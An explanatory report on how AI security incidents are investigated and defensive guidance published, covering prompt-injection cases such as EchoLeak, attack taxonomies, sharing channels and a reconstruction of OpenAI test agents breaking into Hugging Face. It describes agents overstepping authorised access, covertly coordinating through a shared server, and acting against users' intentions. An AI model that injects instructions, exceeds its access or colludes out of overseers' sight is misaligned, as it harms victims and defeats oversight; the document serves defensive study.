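# Rapid analysis of AI security incidents: investigating quickly and publishing defensive guidance

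## What an AI security incident is and why defenders want guidance within days

An AI security incident is an event in which someone attacks or misuses an AI system, or in which an AI system itself gains access that nobody authorised it to have. After an incident, organisations with similar systems want to know whether it could happen to them and what to do about it. In rapid analysis, analysts try to answer these questions within days, while the facts are still incomplete. They reconstruct the event, match it to known attack methods and publish defensive advice, which they correct as they learn more. Rapid analysis grew out of ordinary incident response, the work of containing and investigating break-ins to computer networks, and uses most of the same practices.

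The term "AI security incident" covers both flaws that researchers demonstrate and real attacks. Researchers at the firm Aim Security found a flaw, nicknamed EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a user's mail and documents. A crafted email could make Copilot send confidential data to an outsider without the user clicking anything. The method was prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where a model will read it, worded so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. EchoLeak compromised no customers and Microsoft has patched it, but the software security non-profit OWASP includes it among the sample incidents in its *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025). According to the security firm CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026), adversaries injected prompts into legitimate AI tools at more than 90 organisations in 2025 to generate commands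 for stealing credentials and cryptocurrency.

Attackers can also use AI. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, by Palo Alto Networks' incident response team, Unit 42, describes a ransomware case in which a human set the objectives and AI agents did most of the rest. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a browser or a command line, that let it take actions as well as answer questions. The agents mapped the victim's network, searched its source code for passwords and took over its administrator credentials.

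Some AI security incidents involve no outside attacker. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### No agreed definition

OWASP wrote in July 2025 that there was no widely accepted definition of an AI incident and that no authoritative government body had issued one. OWASP defines the term broadly, as any event where an AI system's behaviour or misbehaviour leads to "unintended, harmful, or risk-elevating outcomes". That definition covers the Air Canada case, in which the airline lost at a tribunal because its customer-service chatbot had invented a refund policy. The case does not meet the narrower definition of a security incident, because nobody attacked the chatbot and it did not gain access to anything.

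The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) sorts AI security incidents into five domains, according to the route of attack and the part affected: data, model, deployment, infrastructure and user interaction. Prompt injection falls under deployment, as does "rogue agentic AI", meaning agents that take unexpected actions. Phishing emails written with a model's help fall under user interaction. Its executive summary uses four other groups (performance failures, security vulnerabilities, bias and misuse), which suggests that how to classify incidents is still unsettled.

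At a workshop in May 2026, the US standards institute NIST proposed two categories of incident, which *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) sets out with working definitions. In an "AI cybersecurity incident", someone compromises, or is about to compromise, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system or of systems that depend on it. In an "AI-induced incident", the development, use or malfunction of AI causes harm. EchoLeak would be a cybersecurity incident. The ransomware case and the Hugging Face intrusion would presumably both count as AI-induced, although the victims of either would have called their ordinary security team. *Expect the unexpected*, by Kumakaw, a manager at Google, instead separates incidents that concern the security of a system from those that concern the output and logic of a model. A prompt injection that leaks data seems to fit both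 descriptions. The choice of category matters because it determines which team handles the case and whether anyone's statistics include it.

### The vocabulary of an attack

Prompt injection is direct when the attacker types instructions into the model's interface, and indirect when the instructions are in a web page, email or document that the model reads while working. The indirect form is the dangerous one for agents. OWASP describes a demonstration in which researchers, without exploiting a software bug, used hidden text on a web page to make OpenAI's browsing agent, Operator, fetch private data from a site where the user had logged in and send it elsewhere.

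That fits awkwardly with the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) system, the public register that gives each disclosed flaw in a product its own number so that people in different companies can be sure they mean the same one. EchoLeak could be given a number, CVE-2025-32711, because it was a specific flaw in a specific product that Microsoft could fix. Language models' general tendency to follow instructions they come across has no CVE number, and there is no patch for it.

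An indicator of compromise is a trace, such as a network address or a file's fingerprint, that others can search for in their own systems. OWASP also counts prompts as indicators, because the wording of an input may be the only sign that an attack took place. Unit 42 found other traces left by AI agents, including structured text files that the agents used to pass information to one another.

Analysts describe what an attacker did, as opposed to what the attacker left behind, at three levels. The tactic is the attacker's aim at a given moment, the technique is the general method of achieving it, and the procedure is the specific steps taken in one case. The non-profit MITRE publishes two catalogues of tactics and techniques: ATT&CK for attacks on computer networks and ATLAS for attacks on AI systems.

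In an invented incident, a travel agency runs an AI assistant that reads incoming mail, searches shared folders and writes replies. An outsider sends a booking enquiry that hides instructions for the assistant. The reply contains a supplier's password, which the outsider uses to log in to the supplier's website the next morning.

| Tactic | Technique | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Execution: make the assistant do the outsider's bidding | LLM Prompt Injection (ATLAS) | The booking enquiry contains instructions to the assistant |
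| Credential access: obtain a password | Credentials in Files (ATT&CK) | The assistant finds the password in a shared spreadsheet and copies it into its reply |
| Initial access: get into the supplier's system | Valid Accounts (ATT&CK) | The outsider logs in with the agency's own password |

The next attacker will change the details in the right-hand column, such as the sender, pretext and folder. Indicators of compromise come from these details, so they go out of date when the details change. In *M-Trends 2026*, the annual review by Google's incident responders at Mandiant, Kutscher (2026) warns defenders against relying on fixed indicators alone, because attackers now change their infrastructure so quickly. The techniques in the middle column last longer, so advice for other defenders, who will face different attackers and wording, tends to focus on them.

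### What differs from ordinary incident response

Microsoft explains on its security blog that responders to an ordinary incident replay what happened, trace the path through the code, find the defect and patch it. If the same input no longer produces the same bad result, the fix works. This routine fails for language models because they draw their output from a probability distribution, so a prompt that causes harm today may cause none tomorrow.

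Replaying an attack without seeing it succeed is weak evidence that it has been fixed. Suppose an injected email succeeds in one run out of twenty. A responder who repairs nothing and replays the email twenty times still has a 36% chance of never seeing the attack succeed (0.95 to the twentieth power), and it takes 59 runs to bring that chance below 5%. These figures assume that the runs are independent, and the replays test only one wording of the email, which the attacker can change.

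Microsoft's approach is to repair in stages and keep monitoring. Within the first hour, responders block known bad inputs and restrict access. Over the next 24 hours, they look for related patterns and widen the blocks. Changes to the model, or to the classifiers that screen its inputs and outputs, come later and have no fixed deadline. After each stage, responders keep testing under varied conditions. Microsoft also accepts that an investigation may narrow down the contributing causes (training data, fine-tuning, the user's context, documents the system retrieved) without ever isolating one defect. Responders who wait for a single root cause before publishing advice may therefore never publish any.

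AI incidents also require different evidence. The Coalition for Secure AI asks organisations to keep the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the users' prompts, the settings and the raw output, since the model may not produce the same output again. For agents, they also need a log of every tool the model called and the arguments it used. AI products tend to record little, delete it early and strip out identities. These practices protect users but, as Microsoft points out, leave investigators with less evidence. Microsoft advises settling that trade-off before an incident. In June 2026 it issued a playbook for reconstructing events inside Copilot and its Azure AI services. TechInformed (2026) reported that security teams were already having to investigate such events.

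Guidance differs on whether responders should contain an incident or preserve evidence first. Microsoft tells them to stop the harm first and investigate in parallel. The Coalition for Secure AI calls for forensic copies before containment. Its containment measures for an assistant with memory include resetting the memory and purging the conversation history, which could destroy evidence such as the injected text.

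Many attacks on AI products, however, exploit ordinary software flaws. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) lists 28 vulnerabilities in AI systems among those first recorded as exploited in the first half of 2026. Attackers who got into LangFlow, a tool for building AI workflows, stole credentials and installed software to mine cryptocurrency. The usual routine of reproducing the flaw, patching it and trying to reproduce it again works as well as before on flaws like these.

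### How fast attackers move

Defenders watch two intervals: from the disclosure of a flaw to its exploitation, and from an intruder's entry to the damage.

Garrity's figures come from his firm VulnCheck's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, which gained 495 entries in the first half of 2026. For 23.43% of them, the earliest evidence of exploitation dates from on or before the day the CVE was published, down from 28.93% in 2025. The median time from CVE publication to inclusion on the list fell from 120 days to 80. Both measures start from CVE publication, which VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) treats as a proxy for when defenders become aware of a flaw. The proxy is rough, because Garrity told Infosecurity Magazine that some flaws had appeared in public advisories and been exploited before they had a CVE entry (*Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before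 Disclosure*, 2026).

CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) gives a far shorter interval. From January to June 2026, 88% of the exploitation that the firm observed of flaws with public proof-of-concept code, a working demonstration of the attack, came within 48 hours of the code's release. The figure excludes flaws without public code. It also seems to count exploitation events rather than flaws, so one widely exploited flaw can affect it strongly. Some of the events may be tests rather than real attacks. After a Linux flaw was disclosed in April, CrowdStrike linked about 94% of the first day's events to testing with the public code. The 48 hours and the 80 days are compatible because many flaws take months to reach a list of exploited flaws, while the first wave of exploitation comes almost immediately after working code becomes public.

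Mandiant measures time to exploit from the release of the patch. Kutscher gives an estimated mean of minus seven days for 2025, which means that exploitation began on average a week before a patch was available. The mean was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A few flaws that attackers exploited in secret for months can lower a mean considerably, so the 2025 figure does not describe the typical case. But when there is no patch, defenders can get only advice on detection and workarounds.

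For the second interval, CrowdStrike's *Global Threat Report* gives an average "breakout time" of 29 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2025, measured from first access to the intruder's move onto another machine. Unit 42 measured the time until data was stolen. KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) puts this at 72 minutes for the fastest quarter of intrusions, down from 285 minutes a year earlier. The Unit 42 data comes from more than 750 cases between October 2024 and September 2025. Both companies' figures include intrusions with and without AI.

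The ransomware case provides the figure that isolates AI's effect on speed. Unit 42 says the whole operation, which used more than 50 ATT&CK techniques, took under 10 hours and would normally have taken human teams around two weeks. This comparison covers one incident, and the two-week figure is the investigators' own estimate. The evidence that AI did the work comes partly from the attacker's statements during the ransom negotiations, though Unit 42 also found traces consistent with AI use.

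It is unclear how much of the general acceleration is due to AI. CrowdStrike says the exploitation window was already shrinking before frontier models, though it expects them to shrink it further. Kutscher does not regard 2025 as the year breaches resulted directly from AI, and reports that the median time an intruder went undetected rose from 11 days to 14. Garrity finds that roughly 200 vulnerabilities reached his list within 31 days of publication, about the same as in 2024 and 2025. Defenders have good reason to act quickly whether or not AI is the cause, but the evidence comes from software flaws and network intrusions. None of these figures measures how quickly attackers copy a published prompt injection.

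Guidance published within days can help organisations that are attacked later, and the 80-day median suggests there are many of them. It comes too late for an organisation whose intruder needs only 29 minutes. US federal agencies already have to act within days on some flaws. Under Binding Operational Directive 26-04, CyberScoop reports, they have three days to fix a flaw that meets all four of the directive's risk criteria, and must also check whether anyone has already used it against them. An agency with that deadline cannot wait three months for an investigation. The cybersecurity agency CISA, which issued the directive, noted that AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and exploitation of the flaw it fixes.

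Such guidance starts with an incident report from a victim, a researcher, or the company whose model took part. Investigators reconstruct the order of events from prompts, tool calls and ordinary network logs. Analysts then match each step to a technique in ATT&CK or ATLAS, or write a new entry where none fits, and link the techniques to mitigations and detection methods. MITRE did this for the AI agent OpenClaw in February 2026. Analysts publish the guidance, often before anyone knows who was responsible, and revise it when later evidence contradicts the first account.

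## Who investigates, and how incident reports reach them

No single organisation sees all of an AI security incident. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face could reconstruct roughly 17,600 automated actions. It had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. Although OpenAI was running the agents, it took at least a week from their first problematic behaviour to realise this, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior*.

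Victims and developers are two of the seven types of organisation that produce fast analysis. Each sees only part of the incident and has a stake in the findings. The times in the table are approximate.

| Investigator | What it can see | How soon it can publish | Its interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | Its own logs, accounts and damaged systems, but seldom the prompts or reasoning of an attacking agent | Days, if its lawyers agree | Reassuring customers and limiting liability |
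| AI developer | Transcripts, tool calls, model versions and training data, but little of the victim's network | Days, once it has linked the incident to its model | Protecting its reputation and trade secrets |
| Security vendor | Attacks on many customers, through its products and investigations | Days to weeks, without customers' names | Selling products and services |
| Catalogue keeper, such as MITRE | Public accounts, confidential submissions and its own analysis | Days for a rapid report, longer for a full catalogue entry | Keeping the catalogue current and companies willing to contribute |
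| Information-sharing body | Whatever its members pass on | Hours or days to members, perhaps never to the public | Keeping its members' trust and funding |
| Government agency | Reports from many sectors, intelligence, and evidence that the law lets it demand | Days for an alert, months for a formal review | Public security, sometimes alongside a criminal case |
| Outside team given access | Whatever the developer agrees to show | Days for basic facts, weeks or months for causes | A reputation for independence, and access next time |

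One company can appear in several rows. Microsoft makes Copilot (the product in the EchoLeak case), sells security software, and helped MITRE set up its incident-sharing scheme. Self-interest affects which incidents an organisation writes up and which details it leaves out, even when its account is true. A victim may prefer to stress the attacker's skill, and the developer of the attacking model the victim's weak defences. Facts that both report deserve more trust than facts that only one reports.

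### MITRE's AI Incident Sharing

Most analysts are neither the victim nor the developer, so they depend on others to send them reports. MITRE collects reports through AI Incident Sharing, which it announced on 2 October 2024. Its Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a privately funded research group, built the scheme with more than 15 companies, including CrowdStrike, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. According to MITRE (2024), the scheme covers attacks and accidents involving AI systems in operation.

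Anyone can submit an incident through a public website. The form covers the affected AI components, the wider system and its users, the attacker, and how the incident was discovered. Colter, Bendelac and colleagues based the record on STIX 2.1, a standard format for exchanging threat information between computers (*Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI*, 2024), so security teams can handle an AI incident with tools they already use for other threats. Few fields are compulsory. Christina Liaghati, who manages MITRE's work on trustworthy and secure AI, said in IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident-sharing initiative* that this was deliberate, to make reporting easier.

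MITRE then sanitises and anonymises the report to protect the submitter's reputation. The launch announcements do not explain how it does this. MITRE also considers the submitter's organisation for membership of a trusted community that receives the anonymised data. IT Brew says organisations get membership in exchange for a report, but MITRE promises only to consider them.

In the invented travel agency example, an assistant emailed a supplier's password to an outsider. The agency's report would describe the assistant and its model, the mailbox and shared folders it could reach, the booking enquiry with the hidden instructions, and the strange login that revealed the attack. Members of the community might eventually read only that a small firm's mail assistant had disclosed a password after an indirect prompt injection. That is enough for them to check their own assistants, but they would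 struggle to tell whether two similar reports described the same attack. The agency would also have to warn the supplier separately.

Anonymity probably works less well for unusual incidents. Only a few companies train frontier models, so an account of an unreleased model escaping its test environment would point to one of them even without the company's name.

MITRE compares the scheme to two others it operates: the public CVE list and ASIAS, a US aviation database that pools safety data to identify hazards. AI Incident Sharing is closer to ASIAS because it keeps information within a trusted group, which makes contributors more likely to be candid about their own failures. However, organisations outside the group learn nothing until MITRE publishes something more general.

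MITRE does not appear to have published any figures on the scheme's use, such as the number of reports or of organisations receiving them. *Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense* (Sundar, 2025) listed faster incident sharing among the Center's aims for 2025 but gave no numbers either. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how much of MITRE's published work is based on confidential reports and how much on incidents that were already public.

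### Sharing between companies

In the United States, companies usually exchange warnings about attacks through an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), which serves the operators in one sector, such as water, finance or health care. Visner (2026), who chairs the board of the space industry's ISAC, told a congressional subcommittee that members lead these centres and provide most of their funding. Members can therefore trust the centre with embarrassing information, but its first duty is to them rather than to the public.

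AI does not seem to have its own ISAC yet. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed one, which would be the first to cover a technology rather than a sector. In February 2026, Nick Andersen, who leads cybersecurity at CISA, said there was no timeline for creating it. Cybersecurity Dive reported that a draft memo on how to implement the plan was still circulating between government departments.

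Part of the difficulty is overlap with what companies already do. According to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026), Andersen did not want the new centre to resemble existing private groups too closely. He also wanted to get the design right so that the industry would not set up a parallel group later. In *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, the information technology industry's ISAC (IT-ISAC) doubts that a new centre is the best route and argues for using existing ones.

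The leading developers already have their own channel through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit whose six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Frontier Model Forum, *The AI Security Landscape*). The Forum's director, Meserole (2026), told Congress that it runs a private channel for information about frontier AI capabilities, vulnerabilities and threats. The channel is useful if an attacker moves from one company's model to another's, but it does less for the many businesses that buy those models and run agents on them, since they are not members.

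On 4 August 2026, members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 technology organisations centred on the chipmaker NVIDIA, proposed a broader scheme called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) and invited contributions to it. The draft described in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* provides for confidential reports of incidents and near misses, prompt notice to affected organisations, and joint analysis. SAFE could then publish detection rules, tests and response guidance for everyone. Because no single vendor would control the findings, SAFE would address one of the conflicts of interest in the table.

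### Government channels

NIST's workshop slides *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguish incident reporting, which is a formal notification to a designated authority, from information sharing, which is a continuing exchange in several directions. The US government has so far relied mostly on voluntary sharing for AI.

CISA's main contribution is the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (CISA, 2025), which it released on 14 January 2025 through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its partnership with industry and foreign governments. The playbook is voluntary and explains how partners can share information about incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems, what protections apply to that information, and what CISA will do when it receives it.

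Companies' willingness to share depends partly on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects those that exchange threat indicators from some liability and antitrust claims. The law lapsed on 30 September 2025 and was then temporarily extended to September 2026, according to the Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI*. It was evidently extended again, because CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reported in November 2026 that it was due to expire the following month. A company's lawyers will find it hard to approve a lasting arrangement while the law's protections remain temporary. The agency CISA also has fewer people to act on what it receives, and the Atlantic Council says these workforce cuts have reduced its readiness.

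A newer US programme, Gold Eagle, looks similar but handles software vulnerabilities that AI models discover. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains that it checks reports and removes duplicates before vendors receive them. According to Faegre Drinker (2026), a CISA fact sheet of 14 August 2026 narrowed the programme considerably, to a sorting layer for an existing disclosure system. An agent's misuse of its access fits poorly into such a system, as prompt injection does into the CVE list.

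The US government was still working on a reporting system for AI developers in November 2026. CNA reported that members of President Trump's AI task force met on 12 November and discussed national standards for reporting safety incidents, as well as ways for operators of critical infrastructure to come forward without fear of legal consequences. The same month, NIST published its findings from the May workshop, where participants asked for common reporting formats and better coordination of information sharing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency are developing voluntary guidance on incident response.

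Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit, wants the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, with CISA as lead agency. Johnson (2026) writes in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* that designation would open up federal incident response services and threat intelligence, often for free. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, told Johnson that he expects the designation to eventually cover at least frontier models, but that choosing a lead agency would start a turf war.

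The EU relies more on legal duties. Its NIS2 Directive sets cybersecurity obligations for 18 critical sectors, and the Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of digital products to provide ways of disclosing vulnerabilities. The Atlantic Council notes that a UK bill with similar aims, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, is before Parliament. These general cybersecurity measures apply to an AI incident only if it affects a service or product they cover. The EU's AI Act comes closer to a dedicated channel, because it requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, though these reports go to a regulator rather than to other defenders. The UK's AI Security Institute can produce its own evidence by testing models. In August 2026 it reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had engaged in sustained, potentially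 harmful activity against real people and organisations.

### What outside investigators ask for

Reports sent through any of these channels contain only what the sender knows and chooses to include. After the Hugging Face intrusion, METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous capabilities, called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation. Under its proposal, independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them in depth.

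Under METR's proposal, as The Decoder describes it, investigators would examine both what happened and why. They would ask which models took part, under what conditions and safeguards, whether agents deceived people or colluded with one another, and how the agents' reasoning changed during the incident. They would also ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedy would remove the cause.

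To answer them, METR says, investigators need to be able to:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations;
- read complete transcripts, or use the original environments, to reconstruct what happened;
- interview the developer's staff;
- search the training data with automated classifiers, for instance to count how often similar incidents occurred during training.

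METR wants access to the models as well as the transcripts, because a transcript shows only what an agent did on one occasion, not how it would have behaved with a different instruction or a stricter safeguard. For the most thorough investigations, METR would add ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes. An ablation test comes closer to establishing a cause than a search of the training data, which may show that similar behaviour earned rewards in training but provides only a correlation.

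When a company only uses AI agents, the evidence about an incident may be spread across several firms. The company may have the agent's prompts, while the model provider, the cloud company and the suppliers of the agent's tools each hold other records. Participants at the NIST workshop called for stronger contract terms on incident notification and vendors' responsibilities, ExecutiveGov reports. Without such terms, a supplier may have no obligation to tell the company anything during an incident.

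METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower initial inquiries to establish basic facts sooner. The narrower inquiries matter more for defensive guidance, because another company running agents can restrict its agents' network access as soon as it knows how an agent got out, without waiting to learn which training run made the agent inclined to try. The developer needs the full investigation, because its next model may do the same thing if the developer misunderstands the cause.

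### Should AI have an accident investigator?

METR's proposal relies on companies agreeing to it, whereas air-accident investigators do not need the airline's consent. The US National Transportation Safety Board, for example, can compel evidence, and the law keeps its reports out of civil damages suits so that it can focus on preventing accidents. The board usually publishes a preliminary report within about a month and a final one after a year or more.

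The main argument for a similar body for AI is that companies control too much of what the public learns. According to CNA, OpenAI and other developers have disclosed agents' breakouts weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. Even invited investigators face limits. METR spent six days at OpenAI, but its work did not cover the company's own investigation or remedies, according to a summary reposted by beSpacific (2026). OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR said that no redactions were important to its conclusions except where noted. METR took no payment for the assessment, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, but it still needs developers' goodwill to get access to the next case.

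The United States had a body of this sort for cybersecurity, the Cyber Safety Review Board. The Atlantic Council recounts that the board investigated the 2023 compromise of Microsoft's Exchange Online email service and that the government dissolved it in early 2025. The board was weaker than its aviation counterpart because it could not compel evidence, but it could publicly criticize a large company and did not depend on that company for business.

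One objection to having a public body investigate is the cost. METR estimated that its work at OpenAI used about $400,000 worth of model output at public prices, mostly to examine a single week of activity, and OpenAI paid for it. A public body would need its own budget for computing and for researchers who could earn far more at the companies under investigation. It could not investigate every incident, since METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 had already documented 44 in which agents acted against their users' intentions. A severity threshold would keep the number of cases manageable, though someone other than the developer would have to apply it.

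Secrecy is a harder problem. Investigators would handle unreleased models, training data and details of flaws that others could exploit, which would make them targets too. METR (2026) has disclosed two near misses. In March 2026 attackers stole a key to its account for public models and ran up substantial usage, and in May others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. Neither did much damage, but a body holding every developer's secrets would attract more capable attackers. Some companies have also been reluctant to give the White House sensitive information about their AI and cybersecurity work, according to TechTarget's *News brief*. Investigators can reduce the risk by working on the developer's premises, as METR did, but they then depend on the developer for equipment and access.

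Delay is the most serious objection to relying on an accident investigator for rapid analysis. The Cyber Safety Review Board published its Exchange Online report almost nine months after Microsoft disclosed the intrusion, far too late to help with the first wave of attacks. Issuing a preliminary report, as aviation investigators do, would avoid much of this delay, as would METR's narrow initial inquiry. But even a month is slow compared with how quickly attackers exploit vulnerabilities, so victims, vendors and MITRE would still have to supply the earliest advice. An accident investigator would be most valuable for checking that advice afterwards and obtaining evidence that companies would not otherwise release.

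### What never reaches the record

Published incidents are not a representative sample of all incidents. A researcher who demonstrates an attack on a well-known AI product wants publicity and loses nothing by publishing. A company that has suffered a real attack may lose customers or face a lawsuit if it says so, and it may never have noticed the attack. Participants at the NIST workshop pointed out that ordinary monitoring of networks and accounts can miss prompt injections and unauthorised actions by agents.

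A hypothetical example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose researchers demonstrate 100 attacks in a year and publish 90, while attackers carry out 1,000 real compromises. If victims notice 20% of the compromises and disclose 5% of those, 10 become public. Demonstrations would then make up 90% of the public record, even though real compromises outnumbered them ten to one.

Published incident counts can be hard to interpret. PointGuard AI (2026), a security vendor, announced a tracker with nearly 80 significant incidents from 2025 and 2026, more than half of them in "the first 90 days of 2026". That period must be wrong, because the announcement is dated 18 February, only 49 days into the year. The tracker also includes demonstrated vulnerabilities and draws on research papers and code repositories, so a rising count may partly reflect more research.

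Older records are skewed in another direction, toward incidents with no attacker. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) cites an analysis of 169 AI incidents reported in the media between 1988 and 2021, 95% of which involved no attacker. The true share of attacks may have been higher than 5%, because journalists can learn about a discriminatory algorithm from the people it harms, whereas the theft of a model may be known only to the thief. Most of the period also predates today's language models and agents.

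Attacks can stay hidden for a long time even when the flaw is known. Colter and colleagues describe the ShadowRay case, in which attackers spent seven months exploiting Ray, a system for running AI workloads, to steal data and mine cryptocurrency. Security scans did not flag the flaw, because there was a dispute over whether the missing authorisation check was a vulnerability or a feature.

Near misses are probably the largest gap. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Infosecurity Magazine that he expects them to be the most valuable part of SAFE, since people rarely publish write-ups of an agent that probes a boundary and fails. Confidential channels can fill some of the gap. METR, for example, could document its 44 incidents because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it non-public information. But an organisation can only report incidents it notices, so reports are likely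 to come mostly from companies with good logs and a security team. Small businesses that connect an agent to their email and shared files will be missing from confidential records too.

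## How investigators reconstructed the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

Between 16 July and 26 August 2026, Hugging Face, OpenAI and a team of outside researchers published six main accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion, some of which corrected earlier ones. A full reconstruction needed records from both companies.

### The evidence an AI incident leaves

An ordinary intrusion leaves traces in system logs, such as records of logins, programs run and files opened. An AI incident also leaves records of what the model read and wrote.

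| Record | What it can show | Who held it in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | What the operator asked the agent to do, and any text an outsider slipped in | OpenAI |
| Model output | What the agent answered and, if the developer keeps it, the reasoning it wrote before acting | OpenAI |
| Tool calls | Which commands the agent ran and what came back | OpenAI |
| Memory changes | What an agent stored for later use, by itself or by others | OpenAI, on a server that its agents used as a message board |
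| System logs | Logins, file access and network traffic on the affected machines | Each company, for its own systems |

The Coalition for Secure AI wants organisations to start recording this evidence before an incident. Besides prompts, outputs and tool calls, its framework's logs include the time, the user or machine that acted, the model's name and version, the documents it retrieved and the number of tokens (word fragments) it processed. Logs also need a session identifier, so that investigators can match the model's records with those of other services. In the invented travel agency example, the mail server's records would show when the reply containing the password was sent, and investigators could use the identifier to trace that reply to the booking enquiry that caused it. Without an identifier, an agency that handles hundreds of emails a day would have to match replies to enquiries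 by time and content.

Investigators also need logs from the web servers and databases that the AI system used. The Coalition recommends tracking whether users' input has entered a training dataset, because an attacker's text could then affect a later model. It advises deciding during system design what to keep and for how long, because nobody can store everything.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain that the transcripts they received from OpenAI gave approximate start and end times for each agent's run but no times for individual actions. They estimated those times and checked their method against 20 exact timestamps that OpenAI retrieved for them.

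OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately, but they left messages for one another on a shared server, so the explanation for one agent's behaviour could be in another agent's session. Wijk and colleagues had to work out which agents had written and read the messages, and session identifiers would have been less help with this problem.

### The first disclosure

The first account, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), appeared on 16 July, three days after the company shut the agents out. By then, Hugging Face knew the outline of the attack. A malicious dataset ran code on a server that processes uploads. The intruder then collected credentials, moved into several internal clusters (groups of linked servers) over a weekend, and gained access to a limited set of internal datasets. Hugging Face had already closed the entry route, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced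 the credentials it knew to be affected.

Hugging Face had also concluded that AI agents had carried out the attack from start to finish, but it did not know which model they used. It suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's controls. Both suggestions turned out to be wrong. It was still checking whether the intruder had reached partners' or customers' data.

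Hugging Face gave useful advice despite these gaps. It recommended that users replace their access tokens and review recent account activity, which was sensible whoever was responsible for the attack. It also advised other defenders to have an AI model ready on their own servers before an incident, because it had run into trouble without one.

### Reading 17,000 events with AI

Hugging Face used AI both to detect the intrusion and to reconstruct it. Its monitoring system uses a language model to sort security alerts, and several related alerts together revealed the compromise. The company then ran analysis agents over the log of the attacker's actions, which contained more than 17,000 events. The agents built a timeline, extracted indicators of compromise, listed the credentials the intruder touched and separated real damage from decoy activity.

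By Hugging Face's own estimate, the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. That saving is plausible because a person who spent 30 seconds on each of 17,000 events would need about 142 hours, or three and a half working weeks, before starting to connect them.

Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, using their developers' online services. This required sending large amounts of real attack material, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own servers. This also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials it contained, inside the company.

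Wijk and colleagues later had the same problem at OpenAI, where filters against cyberattacks interfered with their analysis until the company gave them a version of its model without the filters. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* warns responders not to assume that their tools will work on real attacker material. A rehearsal that uses only harmless sample logs would not reveal this problem.

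Some developers give approved defenders access to models with fewer restrictions. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its scheme after the intrusion. Members avoid the cost of running a large model themselves, but they need approval in advance and have to send sensitive evidence to another company. Using an open-weight model requires neither, but the organisation needs the hardware and someone who can operate it.

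The Coalition for Secure AI points out that attackers can target AI forensic tools, as they have targeted conventional ones, and suggests running the AI tools in an isolated environment. An attacker's log contains a lot of text the attacker wrote, which could include a prompt injection aimed at the model that reads it. An analysis agent should therefore not have access to live credentials or permission to change production systems.

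The agents can also make mistakes, and Hugging Face's disclosure does not give an error rate for their analysis. People could estimate it by checking a random sample of the agents' labels. If they checked 300 and found no errors, the true error rate would probably be below 1%, which still allows for up to 170 wrong labels among 17,000 events. That would be accurate enough for a timeline, but not for a list of stolen credentials, where one omission could let the intruder back in.

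### How OpenAI recognised its own agents

On 17 July, the day after the disclosure, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible.

Two days later, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual use of credentials in its research systems. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test in which agents are told to exploit software flaws, and began stopping the test runs that afternoon. They saw no connection with Hugging Face at the time.

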